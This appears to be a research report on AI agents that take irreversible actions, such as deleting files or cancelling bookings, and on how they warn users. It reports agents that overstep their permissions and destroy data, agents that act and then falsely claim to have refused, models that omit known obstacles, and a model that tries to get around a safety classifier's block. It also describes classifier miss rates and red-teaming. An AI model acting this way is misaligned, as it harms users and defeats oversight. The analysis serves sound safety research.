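At Replit and PocketOS, no wording could have helped beforehand, because both agents acted without asking, despite instructions to get permission. Software that holds the command until someone answers could have helped, as could giving the agent no access to the live database. Replit chose the second option after the incident, by separating the databases for development from those for real customers.

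The deleted mirror is a harder case because a prompt could have saved the files only if it had described what the script would do, rather than what the agent meant it to do. Counting the files that belonged to the mirror would have given 7,332, which would not have revealed the problem. A trial run that listed the script's targets without deleting them would have given 55,550, and a developer who expected a few thousand might have stopped.

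Other reports follow the same pattern. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes an agent that tried to remove a folder named `~` that it had created by accident. On the command line, that symbol stands for the user's home folder, which usually holds all their documents, so the command deleted those instead. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on "a handful of reports" of GPT-5.6 deleting files. Most commonly, the model tried to make the name of the home folder point to a temporary one, made a mistake, and deleted the real home folder. In each case, a lay summary based on the agent's intention would have read "Delete a temporary folder", while one based on the location the computer had worked out would have named the home folder.

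However, the people in Sottiaux's reports would rarely have seen this kind of prompt, because most had given the agent full access, with no automatic review and no sandbox (a barrier that limits which files a program can touch).

An agent can also exceed a permission that the user clearly understood. According to Docker, the investor Nick Davidov used Anthropic's Cowork to organise his wife's desktop and allowed it to delete only temporary Office files, but it deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos. If that account is right, Davidov understood what he had agreed to, and the agent did something else. Docker sells software for isolating programs, so it has a commercial interest in such stories, but the remedy it implies is sensible here. Software should enforce the limits of a permission, because wording alone can't.

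In one of Anthropic's examples of blocked actions, someone asked for read-only access to billing, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. A summary such as "Set up billing access" would have described both the request and the action. Naming the role's powers would have shown readers the difference.

### Why incidents can't give a rate

Incident reports can't show how often agents destroy data, because they give neither the total number of losses nor the number of occasions when a loss could have happened. People write about 48,218 deleted files, but not about a successful tidy-up or a folder they restored from the bin. A dozen such reports could come from an agent that destroys data once in a thousand deletions or once in ten million. Sottiaux's "handful" isn't a rate either, since it has no denominator.

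The reports also overrepresent losses that someone notices. A missing database stops the business at once, but Priya might not look for her files until the spring, and a stranger who reads a wrongly shared spreadsheet has no reason to report it. Nearly all the detailed accounts come from programmers, who know how to read a log and where to report a problem.

Some reports get the cause or the damage wrong. People on Hacker News discussed a claim that Claude Code kept destroying a developer's unsaved work. The developer later traced the losses to a tool of their own that was running in the background. *Claude Code ate my repo*, from spikelab, describes 876 files missing from Git's records, discovered after the writer noticed an odd number in a sidebar, but the files were still on the disk.

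Companies that run agents could measure how often deletions cause unwanted losses. They would have to count deletions, check a random sample of them for unwanted losses, and record whether the user had seen a prompt, the prompt's wording, and whether the data was recovered. Anthropic's review of flagged sessions covers some of this, but it lacks the random sample and the text of the prompts.

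## Tests of whether models recognise irreversible actions and say so

Incident reports rarely show whether the model could have given a better warning. Researchers can check this in simulated offices and shops, because they decide what each folder or account contains and keep a full record of what the agent looked at, did and wrote.

To write the longest description of Martin's deletion, an agent has to find out what the call will affect by looking in the folder and noticing Priya's 38 files. It also has to judge whether anyone could restore them, and tell Martin what it found.

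*LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) tested separately whether models know about a risk in general, identify it in a given situation and avoid it when acting. Models that had the general knowledge often failed to identify the risk in a given situation, or took the risky action anyway. So a model that can explain why permanent deletion is dangerous may still delete a folder without comment.

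### Finding out what an action will touch

Most requests take something for granted. "Cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" assumes that only one reservation fits the name, and "Delete the folder 'Q3 Drafts'. It is empty" makes a claim that may be false. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, propose that an agent may act only if every claim behind the action meets one of three conditions:

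1. **Settled:** what the agent has seen shows that the claim is true. For example, a search that lists every match returned one reservation.
2. **Answered:** the agent raised the question, and the user either resolved it or approved the action as it stood.
3. **Disclosed:** the agent told the user about the doubt while the action could still be undone.

An agent that can restore a cancelled reservation may therefore cancel first and mention the second Sophia Silva straight afterwards. If the cancellation is permanent, the agent has to check or ask before cancelling.

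To test this, the researchers wrote 16 requests like the one about Sophia Silva and gave agents tools to search, open records and take one permanent action. When two records fitted the request equally well, they varied only what the search revealed about the second. They tested 36 earlier agents and the latest Claude and GPT models available to them in October 2026 (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra). They ran nearly every agent 80 times on each version it was given.

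| What the search returned | Earlier agents that acted in most runs | Share of runs in which earlier agents acted | Same share for each of the three newest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 33 of 36 | 80% | 96% to 100% |
| One of two, with no sign of the other | 32 of 36 | 79% | 93% to 100% |
| One of two, with the limit mentioned only in the tool's description | 32 of 36 | 84% | 38% to 81% |
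| One of two, with a note that others may match | 29 of 35 | 79% | 3% to 14% |
| One of two, with a count of two | 23 of 36 | 54% | 0% |
| Both records | 6 of 36 | 20% | 0% |

The agent was right to act when only one record matched. When two matched, it had no way to determine which one the user meant, so it should have asked.

Most earlier agents cancelled the one reservation they could see, even though a count of two shows as clearly as a list that a second exists. Ignorance of the count doesn't explain this, because most of them gave the right number when the researchers asked for it separately, and many mentioned it in their reasoning just before acting.

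Earlier agents that opened the second record rarely went on to act, while about three quarters of the others did. The agents chose whether to open it, so this alone doesn't prove that opening it kept them from acting. But when the researchers raised the reasoning effort of one model, gpt-oss-120b, from low to high, the share of runs in which it opened the second record rose from 8% to 95%, and the share in which it acted fell from 95% to 3%.

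The newest models opened the second record every time they saw a count, and never acted afterwards. For each model, no actions in 80 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.7%. The real uncertainty is larger, because the 80 runs were 16 requests repeated five times, which provide less evidence than 80 different requests.

In a second set of tasks, the user asked the agent to delete or close something and gave a false reason, such as that a folder was empty when it contained one item. When a count contradicted the user, 27 of the earlier agents still carried out the request in 28% of runs. When the user gave no reason, they did so in 67%, which is more defensible because the user may have wanted the contents gone too. The newest models never acted on a false claim.

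But a false claim about a different record made agents more likely to act. When the user added that there was only one reservation, 18 earlier agents acted in 78% of runs, up from 65%, even though the search had found two. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these agents check claims about the record they are about to change but accept claims about other records without checking. The researchers didn't test claims about ownership, such as "Those files are all mine."

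### When the tools hide the answer

With no sign of a second record, even the newest models acted about as often as when only one existed. Zhao and colleagues prove that no agent can avoid this without also asking more often when there is nothing to ask about. Let *p*₁ be the probability that an agent acts before asking when one record matches, and *p*₂ the same probability when two match. Then:

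|*p*₁ − *p*₂| ≤ ε

Here ε measures how well the agent can tell the two situations apart from its lookups. Formally, it is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the two situations in the probability of any set of possible transcripts. If the lookups return the same results in both situations, ε is zero and the two probabilities are equal.

The proof follows the agent one step at a time. The agent starts with the same request in both situations, so its chance of choosing any particular lookup is the same in both. The results also have the same distribution, so its chance of choosing any particular next step is the same too, and so on until it acts or asks. If a small clue makes ε equal to 0.05, an agent that acts on 90% of single records must still act on at least 85% of double ones.

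The same reasoning applied to people who read "Remove the old drafts from the shared drive" without knowing whether the agent would archive or delete them. For the same reason, an extra instruction has limited effect. Zhao and colleagues told agents to act only within what the user's words authorised, and to ask if several records fitted. When the search showed a count of two, this instruction cut the earlier agents' rate of acting from 54% to 9%. However, with the instruction, 16 of the 36 agents acted on no more than a quarter of the clear requests, and only seven became properly selective. When the search gave no sign of a second record, every agent acted about equally often whether there was one record or two.

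Researchers added a second customer with the same name and postcode to simulated shop tasks from tau-bench, a standard customer-service benchmark. When the lookup returned the wrong customer first, 13 earlier agents changed that person's account in about a quarter of conversations. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in about a fifth.

Returning both customers reduced the errors, but agents then often revealed one customer's data to the other. The best solution was a lookup that required a street address and returned an account only if the address matched. With a truthful user who knew the address, the agent could not reach the wrong account, and it completed 66.5% of tasks, compared with 66.0% when there was no second customer.

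Many real tools have a similar flaw. The researchers used a model to read the code of 418 lookup tools. Of those in everyday use that limit their results, about two in five gave no sign that more existed. Nearly all of these have a limit of at least ten, so two customers would both appear, but 214 files might not all appear. An agent using a tool that stops at 50 could tell Martin it was about to delete 50 files, with nothing in the tool's output to suggest that the number was wrong.

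### Looking too late, and looking too much

In *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a test of whether agents in a company follow its rules on who may do what, agents looked something up before their first action in more than 99% of 6,246 runs, but many looked at the wrong thing. In 32.8% of runs where the action was unauthorised, agents did harm before they had enough evidence. The rate was much lower for GPT-6 Astra (7.2%) and Sol (9.7%), which checked the company's policy before acting in 93% of runs.

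Two versions of Gemini 4, Neon and Carbon, looked at almost everything relevant, but in about 46% of runs they opened protected information before or while checking the policy. All of their violations came from reading. Nobody can undo a disclosure, as with the salary spreadsheet that a stranger opened, so a lookup isn't always a safe first step.

*Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) tests whether models notice that reading something can make a later action impossible. In its puzzle, an agent can read records and then travel back in time once to change something, but whatever it has read must stay true. Reading the trap record therefore makes the necessary change impossible. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and the much older GPT-4o-mini read that record in a quarter to three quarters of attempts.

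Afterwards, the three newer models almost always recognised the problem. They either gave up on the change or tried it while saying that it would fail. They could evidently work out the consequence, but often only when it was too late to matter. One reminder in the rules prevented between a third and a half of their mistakes, and repeating it on every record prevented most of them. Although the test involves time travel, an approval prompt also requires the model to work out, before it acts, what its action will make impossible.

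### Judging whether an action can be undone

Once an agent knows what an action will touch, software can help it judge permanence. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, describe a program that intercepts a tool call and searches for a sequence of other calls that would reverse it. A person first describes each tool using five relations, which resemble the R0 to R4 classes of Waghmare and Sufi:

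| Relation | Score for the step |
|---|---|
| Another tool exactly reverses the action | *w* |
| The action is reversible while some condition holds | *w* if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool compensates for it, with some loss | *w* × (1 − loss) |
| The action uses up something irreplaceable | 0 |
| The action has an effect outside the system, such as an email | 0 |

The weight *w*, between 0 and 1, is the person's confidence in the description. A sequence gets the score of its weakest step, and POLAR blocks the call if that score is below 0.80. For example, a compensating step with a weight of 0.9 and a loss of 0.1 scores 0.81 and just passes. Adding one step that sends an email reduces the sequence's score to zero.

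If POLAR had a suitable description of Martin's drive, it would probably allow the agent to move the folder to the bin, because another call can restore it. It would block the permanent deletion and record that it had found no way to reverse it. But POLAR doesn't run the reversing sequence to check that it works, so a mistake in the tool descriptions could make it approve an action that nobody can undo.

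Another option is to ask a model whether an action is reversible. The POLAR paper includes a prompt that requires a one-word answer, "REVERSIBLE" or "IRREVERSIBLE", but reports no score for it. Kang and colleagues instead scored a more elaborate critic, in which GPT-4o-mini assesses each call in two stages. This critic is based on InferAct, a method of reasoning about what the user intended, so the results don't depend only on how well the model judges reversibility. The table shows task reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, in simulated customer-service jobs, averaged over the six models that acted as the agent.

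| Type of job | No check | Model critic | POLAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Shop | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Telecoms | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

POLAR beat the critic with all six models on the airline jobs, but with only one on the shop jobs and one on the telecoms jobs.

These scores measure how well the agent did its job, so they don't show which method judges reversibility more accurately. In the shop, POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges because they had effects outside the system, although a return or exchange can be what the customer wants. Even its success with the airline may have little to do with the search, because a version without usable reversing steps, which refused nearly every change, improved the reward by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version in the same tests. Nobody checked which of the 1,745 blocked calls would have done harm.

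POLAR's verdict might be more useful for warning the user than for blocking the action. One mode of the program asks the user for consent with a question based on the step that failed. Its general wording is that the action "cannot be safely undone by me", which correctly leaves open that someone else could undo it. Kang and colleagues give no results for this mode because their surviving records of it conflict.

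An earlier study tested models' judgement more directly. Zhang, Schoop and colleagues (2024), in *From Interaction to Impact*, a team mostly from Apple, worked with 12 experts to classify the effects of actions in mobile apps. Their ten categories include effects on other people, reversibility and whether undoing the action leaves traces. For reversibility, the options are:

- reversible in one step
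- reversible in several steps
- reversible only within a time limit
- dependent on the stage, as when an order can be cancelled before it ships but must be returned afterwards
- irreversible without outside help.

Five models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, chose the same option as the human annotators in 47% to 67% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. Model error doesn't fully explain the mismatches, because the first two annotators agreed with each other only 55.5% of the time. A reader and a model could likewise understand an action and still disagree about whether it is "reversible in several steps", which is another reason to state the steps and the deadline for undoing it instead of a category.

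The models also rated each action's overall impact as minimal, moderate or significant. The best result was 58%, compared with 49% for always answering "moderate". Many errors were false alarms. GPT-4, for instance, rated clearing a calculator's history as significant even though the history was already empty.

Newer models respond to permanence when they judge a proposed action. In matched scenarios from Pochampally's DelegationBench, models chose to go ahead 16.7 to 63.3 percentage points less often when the action was irreversible, although some of the pairs also differed in other ways. Whether other people would see the result made almost no difference for most models. If agents on shared drives behave the same way, the permanence of a deletion might make them less likely to proceed, while its effect on Priya might make little difference.

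Agreement with human judges was a poor measure of whether models recognise irreversible actions. Pochampally wrote a simple rule that looked for certain risky words and phrases. The rule agreed with the judges more often than eight of the ten models did, but its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs. A model that reacts to the word "permanently" could likewise look careful but miss a deletion whose only sign of permanence is a setting.

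### From judging to asking

In Pochampally's tests, every model stopped to ask less often when carrying out tasks with tools than it said an agent should when judging a proposed action. One model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Showing a model an action and asking "Should the agent check first?" can therefore greatly overstate how often the model will check when it acts.

Small models may not ask for confirmation even when explicitly instructed to. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, set up a simulated office where the instructions required confirmation before any irreversible action. They counted an action as destructive if it deleted data, reached other people or moved money. In one set of tests, a small open model made 94 deletions and sends without confirmation. Training reduced the problem, but less for unfamiliar tools.

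### Telling the user

To test disclosure, Zhao and colleagues made the permanent actions reversible. They gave 13 earlier agents a tool for restoring records and told them the action could be undone. An agent could now reasonably cancel one of Sophia Silva's two reservations, as long as it told the user about the other.

The undo tool made agents that had previously held back act more often, but it didn't make them more open about the doubt. Of the 12 agents that acted when the search counted two records, 11 told the user about the other record in at most half of the runs in which they acted. This partly defeats the tool's purpose, because a user who doesn't know about the second reservation has no reason to restore the first.

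Some agents disclosed the doubt too late. In 63% of the runs in which Qwen3.5-27B permanently cancelled a reservation, it mentioned the other one only after cancelling.

The newest models didn't take the undo test, but a reply from one of them, Claude Opus 5.5, shows what a good message looks like. After opening both reservations, it listed the route, date and fare of each. It told the user that it hadn't cancelled anything, that cancelling couldn't be undone, and that it needed to know which reservation to cancel. The user therefore learned that the action was permanent, and that the model was unsure which reservation they meant, while they could still decide. This is only one example, and the researchers didn't count how often agents mentioned that an action was permanent.

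### Agents that act and then claim to have refused

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act in one version of each task, but a single change in the other means it should refuse or ask, for example because two sources now disagree about which document is approved. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs.

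For the versions where agents should have stopped, the researchers compared the log of tool calls with a judge model's reading of the final message:

| What the agent did | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Held back and said so | 59.9% |
| Held back without clearly saying so | 17.8% |
| Went ahead and didn't claim otherwise | 19.7% |
| Went ahead and then claimed to have refused | 2.6% |

The last group contains 115 runs, or 2.6% of the total. About half of the tasks asked only for information, so this figure understates the problem for agents that change things. Tasks that involved a change account for 98 of the 115 runs, or about 4.4% of all runs on such tasks. The rate on these tasks was 10.1% for GPT-5.1 and 8.6% for GPT-5.2.

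In one flight-booking task, seven models cancelled the reservation before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. A traveller who is told "I can't make this change" will assume that the original booking still exists. Liu and colleagues describe these actions as irreversible, but their check covers any important change, so a user could perhaps have undone some of them, though only after discovering that the message was wrong.

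In tasks where the problem became apparent only during the work, 74% of the agents that should have stopped but didn't had already received the relevant information from a tool. Models refused only slightly more often when the task involved a change (63.0% of runs) than when it asked only for information (62.0%).

### Doing more than the user asked

An agent can also create a side effect by exceeding its authority. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects 44 real cases of this and builds 286 simulated tasks from them. In one task, a user wants help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix but also posts the user's sensitive code in a reply without permission.

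The researchers ran every task with four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three programs for running agents, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of them. The rate ranged from 10.5% for one setup with GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one with GLM 5.3, and more reasoning effort barely changed the average.

The researchers based every task on a situation in which an agent had overstepped, so the result doesn't show that agents overstep in a fifth of ordinary tasks. But they counted only the unauthorised actions they had listed in advance, so they may have missed others.

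In matched tasks, the rate was 17.9% when the unauthorised action would cause direct harm and 20.8% when it wouldn't. This difference could be due to chance. These agents seem to have given little weight to the consequences, much like those that refused equally often whether or not a task involved a change.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the others. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, the software and the type of task, but agents may still have asked more often in easier cases. The simulated user rejected every unauthorised action that an agent proposed. Real people are less strict, as Yan's experiment showed, so asking would probably protect them less.

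### Which results cover current models

The evidence on current models is mostly about the first ability, finding out what an action will touch:

| Study | Newest models tested |
|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, searches with two matching records | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra |
| *DEPUTYBENCH* | GPT-6 Astra and Sol, Gemini 4 Neon and Carbon |
| Zhang | Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna |
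| Zhang, Li and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GLM 5.3 |
| Pochampally | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Kang and colleagues | Qwen3.5-27B, gpt-oss-120b |
| Zhang, Schoop and colleagues | GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Flash |

The studies in the first three rows cover current models. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 are about one generation behind, and the models in the last four rows are mostly older or much smaller. Models can improve a lot between generations. With the count of two reservations, for example, most earlier agents usually acted and the newest never did. Current models may therefore overstep or falsely claim to have refused less often than the older models did.

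None of these studies directly measures how accurately current models judge whether an action can be undone, or how often they tell the user unprompted. Zhao and colleagues have released their code and prompts, so other researchers could start by giving the newest models the undo tool and counting how often those models mention the second reservation.

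## Attempts to make models flag irreversible consequences reliably

AI companies have published much more about stopping agents from destroying things than about getting them to tell users about permanent effects. The two aims overlap, since an agent that doesn't delete a folder has no deletion to explain. But many permanent deletions are what the user wants, and training an agent to avoid the unwanted ones won't teach it to describe the wanted ones.

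### Training agents not to destroy data

OpenAI noticed that its Codex coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when a user edited files while the agent was still working on them. The agent may restore its own version of the files and wipe out the user's work. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for the model, says that OpenAI addressed this during reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. A simulated user made conflicting edits in the middle of tasks, and the model earned a reward if it didn't revert them. OpenAI also added instructions for Codex to sort out conflicting edits with the user before going on.

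OpenAI built a new test to see whether this had worked. The previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, scored 0.76 for preserving users' changes, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88.

OpenAI had been giving models extra cautionary instructions to keep them from overwriting data, but it trained GPT-5.6 to do without them, according to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The largest version, Sol, scored 0.83 for avoiding overwrites, slightly below GPT-5.5's 0.88. The smallest, Luna, scored 0.73.

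A second score counted only attempts in which the model both preserved the data and completed the task correctly. Sol and GPT-5.5 both got 0.44. If these scores are shares of attempts, Sol kept the user's data safe but got the task wrong in about 39% of attempts. The second score is a useful check on the first, because an agent that did nothing would avoid every overwrite.

Users nevertheless reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted their home folders. A test about users' edits wouldn't necessarily reveal that an agent mishandles a folder's name, so a good score on one kind of data loss offers limited reassurance about another. OpenAI responded by instructing Codex not to reuse the system variables involved, strengthening the automatic checks on risky deletions, and adding more training.

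OpenAI also trains its models to follow a confirmation policy, a set of rules about when an agent must ask the user before acting. In tests where agents operated a computer, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 on confirming financial transactions, 0.99 on high-stakes messages and 0.93 on other confirmations. These scores measure whether the agent asks at the right time. An agent could score well by writing only "Shall I go ahead?", without telling the user what the action would do.

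The most detailed results are in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The researchers gave agents jobs in realistic workplace software, such as email and project management, and made the instructions ambiguous and the files easy to confuse. Every task could still be done safely. The table shows how often the agents caused outcomes that nobody had authorised, with and without the confirmation policy in their instructions:

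| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leaving where it belongs | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised messages to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive actions | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

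The policy cut the older model's overall rate by more than half but made little difference to Astra, perhaps because Astra had already learned most of what the policy requires. The remaining cases are mostly payments and disclosures. A backup can't undo either, so these are when the user most needs a clear description beforehand.

OpenAI designed these tasks to provoke mistakes, so the rates don't apply to ordinary work. It also warns that a model that shows no failures in a test may still fail elsewhere, and that models sometimes recognise when they are being tested. In a separate simulation based on OpenAI employees' coding tasks, Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. Astra still sometimes used privileged access without clear approval, or gave an automated process broader permissions than the job needed.

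### Fewer bad actions, more omissions

OpenAI's next release shows that a model can get better at avoiding harm while getting worse at reporting. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks and scored about the same on most other alignment tests. But in two tests they more often failed to mention what had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

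OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on this called "Blocker Deception". Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays the card's summary that the models were more likely to "omit known obstacles when reporting their work". "Known" means that the agents had the information and left it out, rather than failing to notice an obstacle such as a missing file.

This was a step back from the previous generation. In coding tasks chosen to tempt models into dishonesty, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra, for example by claiming to have checked something it hadn't. When a task called for a web search and the search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to say so ten times as often as Astra.

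OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduced GPT-6.2's omissions. A developer can change such instructions in an afternoon, but they help only where someone has included them. A company that uses the same model in its own software would have to write its own instructions and test that they work there.

An instruction to report obstacles would also not be enough in Martin's case. If the deletion goes smoothly, the agent has met no obstacle, so it could obey the instruction and still not mention that the files are permanently gone.

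### How a grader can teach omission

Reinforcement learning depends on a grader, often another AI model, that scores each attempt. If the grader gives higher scores to reports that make the work sound successful, the model can learn to leave out bad news, even though nobody intended this.

Suppose an agent can't find one of the files it needs. The grader gives 1 point for a report that appears to describe complete success, 0.4 points for an honest account of a partial result, and nothing if it catches the agent hiding the problem. If the grader catches 30% of attempts to hide the missing file, hiding it earns 0.7 points on average, and honesty earns 0.4. Training reinforces whichever behavior earns more, so over thousands of attempts the agent learns to hide such problems.

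Honest reporting scores higher in this example only if the grader catches more than 60% of omissions. That would be difficult, since the better of the two fact-by-fact checks that Fox and colleagues tried on medical notes caught only 36.9%. With a grader of that quality, honesty would score higher only if an honest partial report received more than 0.63 points.

These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's results don't establish that this happened to GPT-6.2. But the example suggests two remedies. A developer can improve the grader, ideally by giving it a record of what went wrong so that it doesn't have to guess, or stop making the model choose between a good score and an honest report.

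### Confessions

OpenAI has tried the second remedy. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (December 2025), Joglekar and colleagues trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to produce a second report, the confession, after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the model was supposed to follow, whether it followed them in letter and spirit, and anything it was unsure about.

A grader scores the confession only for honesty, and that score has no effect on the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated on a test therefore loses no reward by admitting it. In the example of the missing file, the agent might still earn its 0.7 points for a misleading report, but a confession that mentioned the file would score higher than one that didn't. The method assumes that telling the truth is the easiest way to satisfy the honesty grader, which is more plausible for blatant misbehaviour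 than for subtle misbehaviour.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. The share of violations it failed to confess is higher, because the 4.4% also counts cases where the model behaved well. That share would be 22% if the model misbehaved in 20% of cases, and about 9% if it misbehaved in half.

Training improved the honesty of confessions only modestly, because the model often confessed when asked even without training. Many of the failures seem to come from confusion, since a model can't report a mistake it hasn't detected. A confession comes after the work and doesn't prevent the misbehaviour. It could improve a work report, but it would be too late for an approval prompt unless someone adapted the method to plans.

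For lay summaries, the larger problem is that a confession covers only whether the model did as it was told. If Martin asks an agent to delete a folder and it does, the agent has broken no instruction, so an honest and complete confession might never mention that Priya has lost access to the files. Someone would have to add a rule such as "tell the user about anyone else who loses access to files", which the agent could then confess to breaking.

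The basic idea still seems worth borrowing. A developer could have the model write a separate account of an action's effects and reward that account only for accuracy, regardless of the task score. The model would then gain nothing by making a risky step sound routine.

### A second model that allows or blocks

Another approach leaves the acting model unchanged and has a separate model check its actions. The best-documented example is the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces most approval prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier was designed mainly to catch agents that overstep while trying to help and agents that misjudge how much an action will affect. Anthropic had recorded both problems internally, including a case where an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches on a shared server.

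The classifier doesn't check actions that only read files, or ordinary edits inside the user's project, which version control can usually reverse. For all other actions, it receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because a persuasive sentence such as "this target is definitely agent-owned" could lead it to a bad decision. It doesn't receive tool outputs either, since a file could contain text meant to mislead it.

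The classifier then compares the action with more than twenty rules, including rules against causing irreversible loss, deleting things in bulk and changing shared resources that the agent didn't create. These three roughly correspond to permanence, scope and effects on other people. The classifier also checks whether the user authorised this particular action. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name. The classifier is meant to block this, because the job might belong to someone else.

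Because the classifier doesn't see the tools' output, it can't always tell what an action will affect, so Anthropic has begun giving it some of the facts. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, the classifier now receives Git's list of changes not yet saved to the project's history. Before code leaves the computer, the classifier is told whether the destination is public or private. Anthropic made these changes during a two-week trial with Apollo Research, a safety lab that tried to get bad actions past the classifier. On Apollo's deliberately difficult test cases, the share that the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. Several things changed at once, so the trial doesn't show how much Git's list contributed.

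The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter makes a yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking, and a slower stage reconsiders whatever the filter has flagged. Anthropic published results for each:

| Test | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real tool calls by employees | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real cases where an agent overstepped | 6.6% | 17% |
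| Misses on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% figure is the most relevant to everyday accidents, but it comes from only 52 cases. Allowing for sampling error alone, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. For example, when a user said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request), the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

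In those cases the system had enough information for a good warning. It had identified a permanent effect, and the only uncertainty was whether the user had consented, which the user could have settled in seconds. Instead of silently allowing the action, the system could have displayed a question such as "Cleaning this up would permanently overwrite the shared history. Is that what you meant?" Anthropic hasn't reported testing this, and it would add interruptions, which auto mode is meant to reduce.

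Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, acknowledges that the classifier may allow a risky action if the user's intention is ambiguous or if it has too little information about the environment. Both conditions apply to Martin's request to tidy the drive.

### Blocks that nobody hears about

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way to do the job. The agent may ask the user what to do, but it doesn't have to. Claude Code brings in the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If no user is present, the program stops instead.

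This makes sense if the aim is to prevent damage without bothering anyone, but a user can finish a session without learning that the agent tried to delete something permanently. According to Anthropic, about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, had included at least one block since mid-May 2026. The number of those users who knew about it isn't public.

A user who knew that an action had been blocked might withdraw the agent's access to the shared drive, or realise that the request was unclear. The user may also need to know that part of the job is unfinished. They depend on the agent's work report for that, and the GPT-6.2 models tended to leave out obstacles like a blocked action. The reason for the block is already written down, so the program could add it to the report without relying on the agent.

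Agents also differ in how they respond to a block. OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature, Auto-review, and OpenAI tested what agents did just after Auto-review refused a command. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by trying something very similar, while GPT-6 Astra didn't try to get around it in any run.

The classifier also gives no explanation when it allows an action. If Martin had explicitly asked for permanent deletion, the classifier could reasonably have let it through, and he still wouldn't have heard about the 38 files. A checker can block actions well without describing them at all.

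### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a developer builds a checker that flags irreversible actions for the user. It detects 90% of them and raises a false alarm on 5% of the others. An agent takes 10,000 actions, 100 of which are irreversible.

The checker flags 90 of those 100. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 harmless actions, which is 495. The user sees 585 flags, and only 90 of them, about 15%, are right. The harmless actions outnumber the irreversible ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces far more flags than the real cases do. In general:

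share of flags that are right = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Here *p* is the share of actions that are irreversible, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. Better detection hardly increases the share of flags that are correct. If a checker caught all 100 irreversible actions with the same 5% false-alarm rate, only 17% of its flags would be correct.

For most flags to be right, the false alarms must number fewer than 90, so the false-alarm rate has to be below 90/9,900, or about 0.9%. For nine flags in ten to be right, it has to be about 0.1%. Anthropic's published rates show what this looks like in practice, if we imagine that a checker for irreversible actions performed as well as the auto mode classifier did on its own task:

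| Checker | Irreversible actions flagged | Harmless actions flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% detection, 5% false alarms | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 90% detection, 0.9% false alarms | 90 | 89 | 50% |
| Rates of Anthropic's fast filter | 93 | 842 | 10% |
| Rates of both stages together | 83 | 40 | 67% |

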